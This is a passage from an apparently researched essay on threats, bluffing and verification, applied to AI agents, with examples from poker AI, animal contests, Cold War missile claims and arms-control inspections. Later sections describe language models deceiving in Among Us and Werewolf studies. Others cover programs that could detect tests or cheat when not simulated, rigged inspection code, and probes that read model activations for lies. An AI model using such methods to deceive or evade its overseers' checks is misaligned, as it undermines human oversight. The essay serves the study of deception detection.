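| Average gain, committed | $250 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Average gain, others | $0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Total loss to targets | $200,000 | $20,000 | $1,000,000 | $150,000 |

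Committed threateners want to be seen when credibility is scarce, meaning that Bob would refuse if everyone threatened him. Bluffers want everyone to stay hidden when credibility is plentiful. Targets always do better if they can see an agent's type. An agent that had to choose before learning its own type, like the system guarding the castle, would prefer visibility when credibility is scarce, because it would average $20 instead of $5. When credibility is plentiful, it would much prefer to be hidden, because it would average $1,000 instead of $150.

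Whether credibility is scarce also depends on the size of the demand. If the threateners asked for only $100, a 1% chance of ruin would be enough to make Bob pay, so 20 committed people would allow all 980 others to bluff successfully. An agent that is bluffing may therefore do best by asking for little.

### Poker

Poker players face almost the same calculation. Suppose there is $100 in the pot, and a player who holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one bets another $100. Her opponent can fold, or he can put in $100 to call for a chance to win $200. Calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff, so she should bluff once for every two times she bets a strong hand. A bluff wins $100 if he folds and loses $100 if he calls, so he should call half the time. If she bet only $50, he would be risking $50 to win $150, and one bet in four should be a bluff.

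But while poker is a good guide to how often agents should bluff, it is a poor guide to whether strong agents want to hide their strength. A poker player with a strong hand wants her opponent to call. With her cards hidden, she wins $150 on average. If he could see them, he would fold, and she would win only the $100 already in the pot. A committed Alice instead wants her target to give in, because a refusal costs her $500.

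Poker also provided early evidence that machines that outplay people still bluff. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In January 2017 Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player hold'em without fixed bet sizes. Their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019.

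These programs learned to bluff by playing against copies of themselves, without being taught to bluff or studying human games. They worked out how much better each alternative action would have done, and chose the better ones more often in future. In a two-player game, this process brings a program's average play closer to an equilibrium that includes bluffs, so a nearly perfect player still bluffs, at a rate that depends on the stakes. However, the rules of poker keep the cards hidden, so the professionals could never look at Libratus's hand, however good they became.

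### Mantis shrimps too soft to fight

A similar balance can arise without calculation. Mantis shrimps are small crustaceans that live in cavities in coral rubble and defend them with clubs that can smash shells. A resident may warn off an intruder by spreading its clubs. But mantis shrimps shed their own shells from time to time, and for four to ten days afterwards they are too soft to fight. David Barash writes in Nautilus' *The Wild World of Threats* (2022) that if a newly moulted animal strikes, it injures itself and not its opponent.

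In a study reported in 1983, Rick Steger and Roy Caldwell let one of these animals settle into a cavity in a small arena, then added a hard-shelled intruder. Hard-shelled residents mostly attacked, and spread their clubs in only 4 of 19 trials. According to Mykietiak (2010), in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, newly moulted residents spread theirs in 15 of 17 trials and always fled if the intruder called the bluff. In Barash's account, most newly moulted residents gave up their cavities promptly, so those 17 trials may include only the residents that put up some resistance.

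Eldridge Adams and Caldwell then varied the relative sizes of resident and intruder. Newly moulted residents were more likely to threaten and less likely to flee when they were larger, although being larger did not make them better able to fight. Those that bluffed also kept their cavities more often than those that didn't.

In the wild, about 85% of the residents that threaten in this way have hard shells, so roughly 15% are bluffing. An intruder that believes the display will usually be right. This looks more like a case where most threats are credible than like Bob's original problem, because a few soft animals are copying many that can fight. Bluffing is still dangerous, because a hard-shelled intruder that enters the cavity anyway often kills the resident.

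*Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, 1998, in American Scientist) describes a model in which threats keep some value despite bluffing on this scale within a species. Biologists had long thought such bluffing would make threats worthless, according to a news release from the University of Rochester, where Adams worked. In the model, each animal knows its own strength but not its opponent's. A resident either threatens or doesn't, and the intruder then attacks or flees. Threatening leaves the resident more open to injury if a stronger intruder attacks, but otherwise has no downside.

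In the stable outcome, the strongest and the weakest residents threaten and those in between don't. The strongest can threaten with little risk because they seldom meet an intruder that can beat them. Residents of middling strength could defeat some of the intruders that a threat would scare away, so they gain too little from threatening to justify the risk of extra injury. The weakest would lose to nearly all of those intruders, so they gain more from scaring them away. The 980 possible bluffers in the button example are interchangeable, but this model suggests that agents with no other way to get what they want have the most to gain from bluffing.

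Animals also seem to respond to the chance of exposure. *Crabs will fake it to avoid a fight, research finds* (2012) reports that Candice Bywater and Robbie Wilson of the University of Queensland studied fiddler crabs with large but weak claws and found that more males bluff when they are less likely to get caught.

These animals feign strength, and it is less clear whether the argument extends to resolve. *Game theory in biology*, a 2023 review, describes a disagreement about displays of how much an animal wants to win. The older reasoning was that animals should ignore such displays, because an animal that hardly cares about winning can fake them. Magnus Enquist replied that faking them is risky, since a half-hearted animal might provoke an opponent that really is willing to fight. Bluffing about resolve can survive only if exposure harms the bluffer. In the button example, the harm is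 a $1,000 loss of reputation. Without that loss, all 980 people would bluff whenever there was any chance of payment. Bob would then refuse everyone, so the committed people would also do better not to threaten him.

### Khrushchev's missiles

Khrushchev bluffed about his strength in the same years that he issued ultimatums over Berlin. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could reach the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and Khrushchev said he now had all the rockets he needed. According to Time, he told an American correspondent that if the United States doubted this, it was welcome to a "peaceful rocket contest".

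Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, traces how Soviet missile claims grew. Late in 1958 Khrushchev began to say that ICBMs were in production. A year later he boasted of having stockpiled enough rockets and warheads to wipe any attacker from the face of the earth. When the head of the CIA suggested that the Soviet Union had few ICBMs, a Soviet commentary replied that counting them from Washington was as useful as "counting crows on the fence".

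Khrushchev also said that the Soviet Union was producing missiles like sausages. In *The Cold War Through the Looking Glass*, his son Sergei, an engineer who worked on Soviet missiles, recalls asking him how he could say that when the country had no more than half a dozen intercontinental missiles. His father laughed and said he wasn't planning to start a war, so the number didn't matter as long as the Americans believed he could hit back.

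US intelligence agencies believed the Soviet Union's missile claims for a while. In late 1957 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 100 ICBMs by 1960, and US Air Force intelligence expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960. Sputnik probably made the claims much more plausible, since a country that could put a satellite into orbit might well be able to build hundreds of missiles.

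Photographs ended the bluff. According to Mihalka, Khrushchev began to retreat from his claims of superiority after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. The first successful Corona spy satellite narrowed the uncertainty that August, though Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961. In mid-1961, American officials' estimates still ranged from "a few" launchers to 125, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. That September, a secret intelligence estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number at 10 to 25. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50.

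The American government then made this public. In October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that contrasted Soviet "bluster" with American nuclear superiority. In excerpts printed by Time, he cited 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of nuclear delivery vehicles. The website Realtime1960s also quotes him as saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. According to Mihalka, the Soviet defense minister still maintained in January 1962 that the socialist camp was stronger than NATO, but said he was willing to presume that the two sides were equal.

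The bluff may have brought Khrushchev some of the respect he wanted. His son Sergei says that when Khrushchev met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, the two men agreed that nuclear parity existed, although the United States had almost ten times as many warheads. In the button example, a bluffer suffers only when the target refuses, but Khrushchev was also harmed by being believed, because his opponent armed itself. Kennedy had campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and Sergei Khrushchev thinks his father's boasts helped the American military get money for new weapons. Mihalka argues that exposure of the bluff then left the Soviet leader embarrassed and facing an American build-up, and that he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 to make up the difference quickly.

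Khrushchev's attitude to inspection changed as his arsenal grew. In 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", which would have let each side fly over the other's territory. Khrushchev rejected it because he feared that the Americans would discover how weak he was and strike first, and he opposed inspections for years for the same reason. When Kennedy suggested a joint flight to the moon in 1961, Khrushchev didn't reply, partly because he feared what American engineers might learn. By 1963 he had several dozen ICBMs of a newer design and thought that everyone would benefit if the Americans knew about them.

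The button example predicts this, since an agent should want secrecy while it is bluffing and visibility once its threats are real. But the evidence is a son's recollection, and by 1963 spy satellites had made secrecy difficult anyway. Mihalka also thinks that later Soviet leaders, once they were strong, pretended to be merely equal. This fits Slantchev's argument about feigning weakness better than the prediction that strong agents want others to see their strength.

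### Paying to stay hidden

All these calculations assume that Bob can't tell who is committed. The Americans could test Khrushchev's bluff by counting launchers, without having to defy him and wait to see whether missiles arrived. In poker the rules keep the cards face down, and one mantis shrimp can't see whether another has recently moulted. Nothing comparable guarantees that capable agents will stay hidden from one another, and if Bob could see who was committed, all 180 bluffs would disappear. It is therefore too strong to say that some bluffing always remains, since it remains only while something keeps Bob from seeing who is committed.

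The reply is that agents can spend resources to hide their bluffs. Czechoslovakia did this in the 1960s, according to a former head of its disinformation section quoted by Mihalka. To mislead NATO about the strength of its army, the general staff fed distorted information to the press and to hundreds of double agents, built fake missile ramps and staged false troop movements. The operation was very costly. NATO never visibly reacted, and the only sign of success was that the Russians insisted on continuing. Khrushchev could have built dummy missiles to back up his claims, but apparently he didn't. Mihalka presumes that the Soviets underestimated what a U-2 could photograph.

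The value of secrecy depends on how many threats are real. With 150 committed people in the example, the 850 others together gain $850,000 by staying hidden, and their targets lose the same amount. The bluffers would spend up to that amount on concealment and the targets up to that amount on inspection, so the outcome would depend on which was cheaper. With only 20 committed people, a bluffer gains nothing on average even when her type is hidden, so she has no reason to pay for secrecy. A committed threatener would pay up to $750 to prove her resolve, provided the proof didn't also show Bob how to disable the button.

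## Whether an agent can prove its resolve without exposing its weaknesses

An agent that proves its strength or resolve may also show its opponent how to beat it. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries on the verge of war. Country A offers country B a share of a disputed territory, and B either accepts or fights. Only B knows whether its army is strong or weak. B also has a weak point in one of two places, and A doesn't know which. A would gain from a surprise attack on the weak point, but it would lose more than it stood to gain if it struck the wrong place, so it doesn't guess. B could prove its strength by letting A's inspectors in, but they would also find the weak point.

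Suppose a strong B would win a war 70% of the time and a weak B 40%, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.10. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong and offers 0.30, the least a weak B would accept. A strong B expects 0.60 from war, so it refuses and fights. If B let the inspectors in, A would raise its offer to 0.60 but also attack the weak point. If the attack cost B 0.15, B would end with 0.45. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, even though both sides would prefer a peaceful split of 0.70 to B and 0.30 to A over war.

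In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) attribute this silence to inspectors learning either everything or nothing. If B could prove its strength while hiding its weak point, it would lose nothing by doing so, and unravelling would then lead weaker types to disclose their strength too. They think AI systems may have the same problem if they can prove things only by handing over their source code, or a neural network whose parts nobody can separate. Alice also has this problem. To prove that her machine will press the button at noon, she may have to let Bob examine it, and he may find out how to jam it.

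### Disclosure with conditions attached

The remedy is for B to disclose only to an opponent that has already tied its own hands:

1. Each side hands its decisions to a commitment device, such as a computer program, which can read the other side's device before it does anything.
2. B's device checks that A's device will offer B a share equal to its proven chance of winning, and will leave the weak point alone.
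3. If so, B's device reveals B's strength and its weak point. A's device makes the offer, and B's device accepts.
4. If not, B's device reveals nothing and punishes A, in this case by fighting.

A strong B now gets 0.70 instead of 0.60, and A gets 0.30 instead of the 0.20 it would expect from fighting a strong B. A learns where the weak point is only after it has bound itself and can no longer attack it.

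If B could only make claims that A couldn't verify, a weak B would claim to be strong in order to get 0.70. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, about devices that can bind their owners but can't prove anything, therefore allows only settlements under which no type would gain by lying. This severe restriction rules out efficiency in Myerson and Satterthwaite's trading problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the restriction. A weak B would still gain by passing for strong, but A's device responds to what B proves, and a weak B can't prove that it is strong.

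Their theorem states which outcomes can be equilibria once agents have such devices. An outcome can be an equilibrium if it is possible and if each player, knowing its own type, expects at least as much from it as that player could secure while the others did their best to punish them. Efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, can therefore be equilibria if they meet this minimum.

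The assumptions are demanding. Every player must be able to prove its exact type and be unable to fake another. Devices must be readable and must bind their owners. The players must also start with the same beliefs about how likely each type is, and share a source of random numbers they all trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 had such abilities. Their peaceful equilibrium also depends on the threat that a device will punish anyone who breaks the agreement, though the device carries out that threat only if someone does.

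The devices in the proof cooperate only if the other devices are exactly the ones specified. DiGiovanni and Clifton also adapt Oesterheld's more flexible programs, which simulate each other before they act. Each program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, which in this version includes disclosing its private information, and a cheat can exploit this. If that chance is 1%, a cheat can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. The programs must also be unable to detect how many simulations deep they are. Otherwise a program could cooperate when simulated and cheat in the real game.

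### Which agreement the two sides would accept

The theorem shows that an efficient equilibrium exists, but agents may not reach it. The table compares three outcomes in the example.

| | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, and A offers 0.30 | 0.60, by fighting | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Disclosure, and B gets its chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Disclosure, and A offers the least B would accept | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

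All three arrangements satisfy the theorem's conditions, including the first, in which war breaks out 30% of the time. A prefers the first to the second, which requires it to give a weak B 0.40 instead of 0.30. A likes the third best, since it keeps everything saved by avoiding war, while B likes the second best. If each side submits a device built for its favourite arrangement, the devices don't match and B discloses nothing.

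Clifton thinks agents that coordinate are unlikely to settle on a wasteful equilibrium, but worries that they might fail to coordinate at all. One suggestion is that if two devices make incompatible demands, they fall back on another agreed way of bargaining before either resorts to punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton add that developers may have to coordinate too, because an AI system trained by one company may be unable to understand commitments encoded in a neural network trained by another.

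Targets of threats have another reason to hesitate before rewarding proof of commitment. If Bob promises to pay anyone who can prove they are committed to carrying out a threat, and not to jam their machines, he will no longer mistake a real threat for a bluff. But he also gives people who weren't committed a reason to become so. He might do better to promise nothing, even if Alice then keeps her evidence to herself.

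### Why capable agents might still not disclose

Clifton also gives reasons why very capable AI systems might be unable or unwilling to use such methods. Building a more readable successor takes time, and a system that does so may fall fatally behind a rival that doesn't. This seems most likely early on, while several systems are competing and none is far ahead. AI systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can redesign themselves or examine a rival's inner workings. Until they gain those abilities, they may be little better than people at proving their intentions.

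Both of these obstacles should shrink as AI systems improve, but a third might remain. A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that no summary can capture it. Others could then assess it only by running simulations that take a lot of computation, and they might still doubt that the civilisation had given them an accurate model of itself.

Even an agent willing to be inspected has to show that what it offers is genuine. Alice could give Bob a copy of the program that controls the button, edited to look more resolute than the original. Bob could insist on reading the program on the machine where it is running, but a different version stored elsewhere might later replace it. He could run the copy to see what it does, but a sophisticated program might detect the test. Letting him read the whole program would also expose whatever else it contains.

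DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a way around the last of these problems. Each agent places a copy of itself in a sealed box, where the copies can read each other in full. They report back only what the devices have agreed to disclose, and if a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. No judge is needed, because the copies make all the decisions. But both sides must trust the box, and the box doesn't prove that the copies match the agents outside.

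Complete access to a genuine copy might still not tell an opponent who would win a fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, gives seven reasons why the strength of AI systems is unusually hard to estimate:

- Test scores don't translate into chances of victory.
- The fighting might take new forms, such as a struggle for control of parts of the internet.
- Nobody knows how well weapons designed for use against people would work against machines.
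- There are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from.
- Training produces strategies that no designer chose and that people can't easily read.
- AI systems may behave differently outside the conditions in which people tested them.
- They make decisions on a much shorter timescale than people do.

Uncertainty needn't cause a war if both sides are equally uncertain, because they may still agree on the odds. Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree, since they may analyse evidence differently and people may be overconfident. Bluffing may also be more effective when little else is known. Some of these points matter less between two AI systems, as neither would be much faster than the other or made of different material. The points also concern strength more than resolve. Alice can prove that her machine will press the button without anyone having to predict the course of a war.

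### Inspections that reveal too much

States that try to limit their weapons face a version of B's problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom make agreements that would save them all a great deal of money. Inspectors with enough access could expose a cheat, so fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why these agreements are rare. In their model, an agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat.

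The problem is that the inspecting side can't bind itself not to use what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton's devices would let it make that commitment.

Iraq is the most striking of Coe and Vaynman's cases. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at its Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials inferred from Iraq's refusals that it was hiding weapons. This inference drives unravelling, but here it was wrong, because Iraq had another reason for keeping the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman believe that there would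 have been no war in 2003 if inspections had been safe for Saddam. That is hard to know, because the United States was already trying to remove him.

Britain had a similar reason to refuse inspections of its army and air force between the world wars. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the head of the navy worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Inspections would have shown France that the British guarantee it relied on against German attack was worth little. Limits on large warships were easier to agree because spies and reporters could see battleships under construction without inspections.

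The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows that a narrower inspection can succeed where a broad one fails. American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed inspecting only one missile factory. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but American officials judged that they could detect enough.

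Coe and Vaynman's three sets of cases cover arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. So the cases are important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending resulted from fear of inspection.

### Proving one fact and nothing else

The sensor at the missile factory revealed one fact and kept the rest hidden. A zero-knowledge proof does this more strictly, convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Physicists have worked out how to apply the idea to nuclear warheads.

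Suppose a country wants credit for dismantling a warhead. The inspector must confirm that the warhead is real without learning its design. The usual proposal is a device that measures the object, keeps the measurement secret behind an "information barrier", and displays only whether the object passed. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, objects that these barriers make inspection systems complex and hard to certify. According to Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, the inspector might also abuse such a device to siphon off secret data, or the owner might abuse it to make harmless objects register as warheads.

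In Glaser and colleagues' method, the device never records the secret. As an analogy, suppose a host wants to prove that two cups hold the same number of marbles without revealing that each holds 37. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two bags, and the inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bag. Both bags now hold 100 marbles, the total agreed in advance, so the inspector learns that the cups matched but not how many marbles they held. If one cup had held only 30, the host would have needed 70 marbles in the bag that went with it, and the inspector would have had a 50% chance of pairing them wrongly and exposing the trick.

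The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. A machine fires them through a reference warhead and the object under test, and detectors behind each one count how many get through. The host has secretly preloaded every detector so that a real warhead brings it up to the agreed total, so a genuine object produces a blank picture. Again, the inspector chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Calculations in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) indicate that the method could detect missing material without revealing any information.

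The method compares an object with a reference, so someone first has to establish that the reference is real. Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes* describes starting with a confirmed nuclear weapon. An inspector also can't use the method to learn how many warheads a country has hidden elsewhere. Who builds the equipment matters too. APS's *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* reports an argument that the equipment should be simple and that both sides should develop it together, so that each can see it is what it is supposed to be.

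A programming competition showed how more complicated equipment can be rigged. The Underhanded C Contest asks people to write code that looks innocent to expert judges but does something malicious. Assadi recounts in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that the organisers of the 2015 contest worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a disarmament scenario. Contestants wrote software for an inspection device with an information barrier. The software had to appear to work correctly during testing but later identify objects that weren't warheads as warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling fakes and keep more of its real weapons. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object containing very little fissile material passed.

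The winning trick might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does. Assadi credits this point to Lennart Heim, who also warned that people can still misinterpret a program they have written together. The contest showed that dishonest inspection code can look honest to experts, but not how often it would fool them. It is also weak evidence against Glaser and colleagues' method, which was designed to rely less on the kind of barrier that the contestants subverted.

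Many claims about strength are harder to check than a claim that two objects match, because they depend on outside tests or on someone's judgement. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no zero-knowledge method can work for all such claims, even if the checker has far more time than the original work took. In one example, a company wants to show that a secret molecule passes certain laboratory tests. A prospective partner can check the results independently only by testing the molecule, which would reveal its structure. But if the partner never tests the right molecule, it can't distinguish an honest company from one that made up its results. B has the same difficulty if the only way to check its defences is to try them where they are weakest.

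The secret can stay hidden if the laboratory attaches a cryptographic signature to each result. The company can then prove that it holds signed passing results for a molecule without revealing which one. But the laboratory still sees the molecule, and both parties have to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results. Coe and Vaynman likewise suggest that a third party could inspect weapons and report only whether a state is complying, but they note that states may doubt the inspector's impartiality.

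Resolve could be easier to prove than strength. An AI system's response to a refusal depends on a computation, and Chiesa and colleagues point to existing zero-knowledge proofs for the outputs of large language models. Alice might therefore be able to prove that a hidden program, given the input that Bob has refused, outputs the order to press the button. But Bob also needs to know that this program controls the button, that nothing can override it, and that a real refusal would give it the same input as the one in the proof. Some of these are facts about physical machinery, which somebody would have to inspect.

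### Evidence that would settle the question

Governments may soon need such proofs to enforce limits on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that AI companies hold many secrets, and that inspectors may face extremely capable opponents with strong reasons to evade them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. The analysis that detects a forbidden training run can also extract a laboratory's working methods from records that looked harmless. A state that fears this will hand over less, which will make its rivals more suspicious and lead them to demand more access.

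Daley recommends that the parties test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, and measure both what the systems detect and what they leak. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, though Daley cautions that this doesn't show the same methods could work against a hostile state. A similar trial could test proofs of resolve. One team would build a system that proves what it will do if refused. A second team would try to fake the proof, and a third would look for a weakness by combining the proof with everything else the team knew. The case for transparency would be much stronger if both attacking teams kept failing even with more capable AI than the builders had. If the third team usually succeeded, Alice would have good reason to stay silent even if she was committed to carrying out her threat.

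The proof wouldn't have to be perfect. In the earlier example with 20 committed people and 980 possible bluffers, Bob should pay anyone who produces a proof as long as fewer than about 18% of the possible bluffers can fake one. States have found it harder to agree on how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements. The treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

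A separate experiment could test whether agents disclose when they can. In the grocery experiment, the language models had no way to prove their price limits. Researchers could repeat it with agents that can prove them, but only by also revealing something the other side could exploit. Only some of the agents would be able to make disclosure conditional on a binding promise. If conditional disclosure led to more deals, agents would be reaching the equilibrium that the theorem describes. DiGiovanni and Clifton believe neural networks could run their program, but how to build such agents is still an open question.

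## Whether growing capability favours the deceiver or the detector

Proofs of resolve help only agents that want to be read. If Alice is bluffing, she doesn't want that, so Bob has to detect the bluff himself, and she can use all her intelligence to stop him. Assadi thinks it unclear whether transparency or obfuscation will prevail in the long run, and warns against extreme confidence either way. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders demonstrate their resolve. People already make some effort to look trustworthy, so future agents might pay a good deal for technology that makes them readable. But technology might also improve deception until nobody could trust the claims that matter in bargaining. Assadi also doubts that AI systems will find it easy to read one another. If they are scaled-up versions of today's neural networks, their code may be about as opaque to them as human brains are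 to people.

The biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins described animal communication as an arms race in *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984). An animal gains if it can predict a rival's next move from small cues, so natural selection favours mind-readers. The rival then gains by giving misleading cues, so selection also favours manipulators, and then more sceptical mind-readers. Both sides can keep improving for a long time without either pulling ahead.

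In an earlier paper on arms races (1979), Dawkins and Krebs explained why one side sometimes pulls ahead. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on rabbits. The stakes in the button example are more even, and neither side has an overwhelming reason to put more effort into this than the other. Seeing through a bluff saves Bob $1,000. If a refusal costs the bluffer $1,000 in reputation, she is $2,000 better off fooling him than being refused.

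### What a lie detector does to bluffing

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with buttons, 20 are committed and 980 could bluff. Without a detector, 180 of the 980 bluff, and the committed threateners press 10 buttons. Now suppose every target has a detector that flags some threats as probable bluffs, and everyone knows how accurate it is.

| | No detector | 30% hit rate, 5% false alarms | 90% hit rate, 5% false alarms | 90% hit rate, 20% false alarms |
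|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffs | 180 | 244 | 10 | 40 |
| Unflagged threats that Bob pays | 50% | 71% | all | all |
| Flagged threats that Bob pays | – | none | 44% | 44% |
| Buttons pressed | 10 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Average gain, committed | $250 | $518 | $958 | $833 |
| Total loss to targets | $200,000 | $200,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The weak detector makes bluffing more common. Bob refuses every threat it flags, because hardly any are real. The threats it lets through look more credible than before, so he pays 71% of those instead of half. A bluffer gets past the detector 70% of the time, so she collects half the time overall (70% of 71%), which is just enough to break even. Bob's greater trust in unflagged threats allows another 64 bluffs. Fewer buttons get pressed because committed threateners nearly always get past the detector and then collect more often.

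As a group, the targets gain nothing from the weak detector. They lose $200,000 with or without it, the same amount they would lose by refusing everyone. The detector instead doubles the committed threateners' average gain.

The strong detector misses only one bluff in ten. If Bob refused every flagged threat, nobody would bluff. But then every flagged threat would be real, and refusing them would be a serious mistake. So he has to pay some flagged threats, and as a result there are still ten bluffs. The detector flags nine of them along with one real threat, and at that ratio paying and refusing are equally good for him.

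Between these two cases, the number of bluffs rises to about 340 as the hit rate climbs towards 50%, then drops to about 18 just past 50%, because a bluffer who collects only on unflagged threats can no longer break even. Detection could therefore improve steadily for years while bluffing became more common. The drop comes at a lower hit rate if backing down costs more. If it cost $3,000, a bluffer would have to collect three times in four to break even, so the drop would come at a hit rate of 25%, and the weak detector would leave about 30 bluffs instead of 244. Without a detector, the higher cost made no difference to the number of bluffs.

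False alarms are dangerous because Bob loses so much by refusing a real threat. By his usual 10% rule, he should refuse a flagged threat only if at least nine in ten flagged threats are bluffs. If a detector deters bluffing, its flags become less reliable, because it catches fewer bluffs but raises just as many false alarms. A target who learned to trust the detector when bluffs were common could end up refusing mostly real threats.

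A detector can cause threats to be carried out where none were before. With 150 committed people instead of 20, Bob pays everyone if he has no detector, and nobody presses a button. With the weak detector, he refuses flagged threats, 97% of which are bluffs. This is sensible, and it cuts the targets' total loss from $1,000,000 to about $812,000. But seven or eight of the threats he refuses are real, and the people who made them press their buttons. Even with the strong detector, about four threats are carried out.

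If liars and lie detectors improve at the same pace, the hit rate and the false alarm rate may not change. Which of them gains more from extra capability seems to depend on whether the detector can observe only an agent's behaviour or can also inspect its internal workings.

### Judging by words and behaviour

People are poor lie detectors. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special aids, whether others were lying. They were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies. If Bob were only this accurate, there would be about 207 bluffs and 8.5 pressed buttons, hardly better than with no detector. Accuracy this close to chance is roughly what one would expect from an arms race in which the same species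 has always been both deceiver and detector. But most of the experiments involved strangers with little at stake and no way to check the facts, so Bob might do better if he could investigate.

Language models give a rough idea of what happens as capability grows. In the party game Among Us, two secret impostors try to kill five crewmates before the crewmates identify them and vote them out. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version. They told the models the rules but didn't suggest how to deceive anyone. Each model earned separate ratings as an impostor and as a crewmate. As in chess, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

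Models trained to reason through reinforcement learning, a process of trial and reward, were much better impostors than the others. As crewmates, they were about as good as smaller models and models without this training. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, the larger one did better as an impostor and the smaller one as a crewmate.

If the same holds for more capable systems, Bob should worry. But the ratings may exaggerate the difference. An impostor is half of its team and a crewmate only a fifth, so one skilled detective changes fewer results than one skilled liar. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without catching anybody. So even if the models differed as much in detecting as in deceiving, their crewmate ratings would probably have been closer together than their impostor ratings. The models also date from April 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best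 ones of late 2026.

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem by scoring single statements instead of games. The study used 100 games of Werewolf, in which two werewolves hide among six other players. After each statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players guessed whether it was. The paper reports that the guesses were right 52% of the time, but its published counts give about 57%. On those counts, the players flagged 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones as deceptive. The werewolves won 70 of the games.

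The Seer and the Doctor, who are on the villagers' side but often have good reasons to withhold information, attracted more suspicion on average than the werewolves did. Detection improved somewhat over the course of a game, as suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to 62% while suspicion of ordinary villagers hardly changed. These figures call for caution because speakers labelled more than two-thirds of all statements deceptive, including most of those by villagers, who have little to lie about, so a judge who disagreed with a label wasn't necessarily wrong.

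Neither game provides much direct evidence about agents far more capable than today's, but there is a general reason to expect the deceiver to have the advantage if the detector can only observe behaviour. Greater capability helps Bob notice smaller slips, but it also helps Alice make fewer of them. If a bluffing Alice says and does exactly what a committed Alice would, Bob can't tell which she is until he refuses, however clever he is.

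This applies best to claims about resolve, because a claim about what Alice would do if refused may have no consequences to observe until it is too late. A claim about strength usually has consequences that a clever detector can look for, as the United States did with satellites when it exposed Khrushchev's missile bluff.

### Reading a network from the inside

A bluffer and a committed threatener would act differently after a refusal, so something inside Alice must differ depending on which she is. If she is an AI system, Bob might be able to detect that difference. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small statistical classifier, trained on examples of lies and honest statements, that uses these activations to estimate whether the model is lying.

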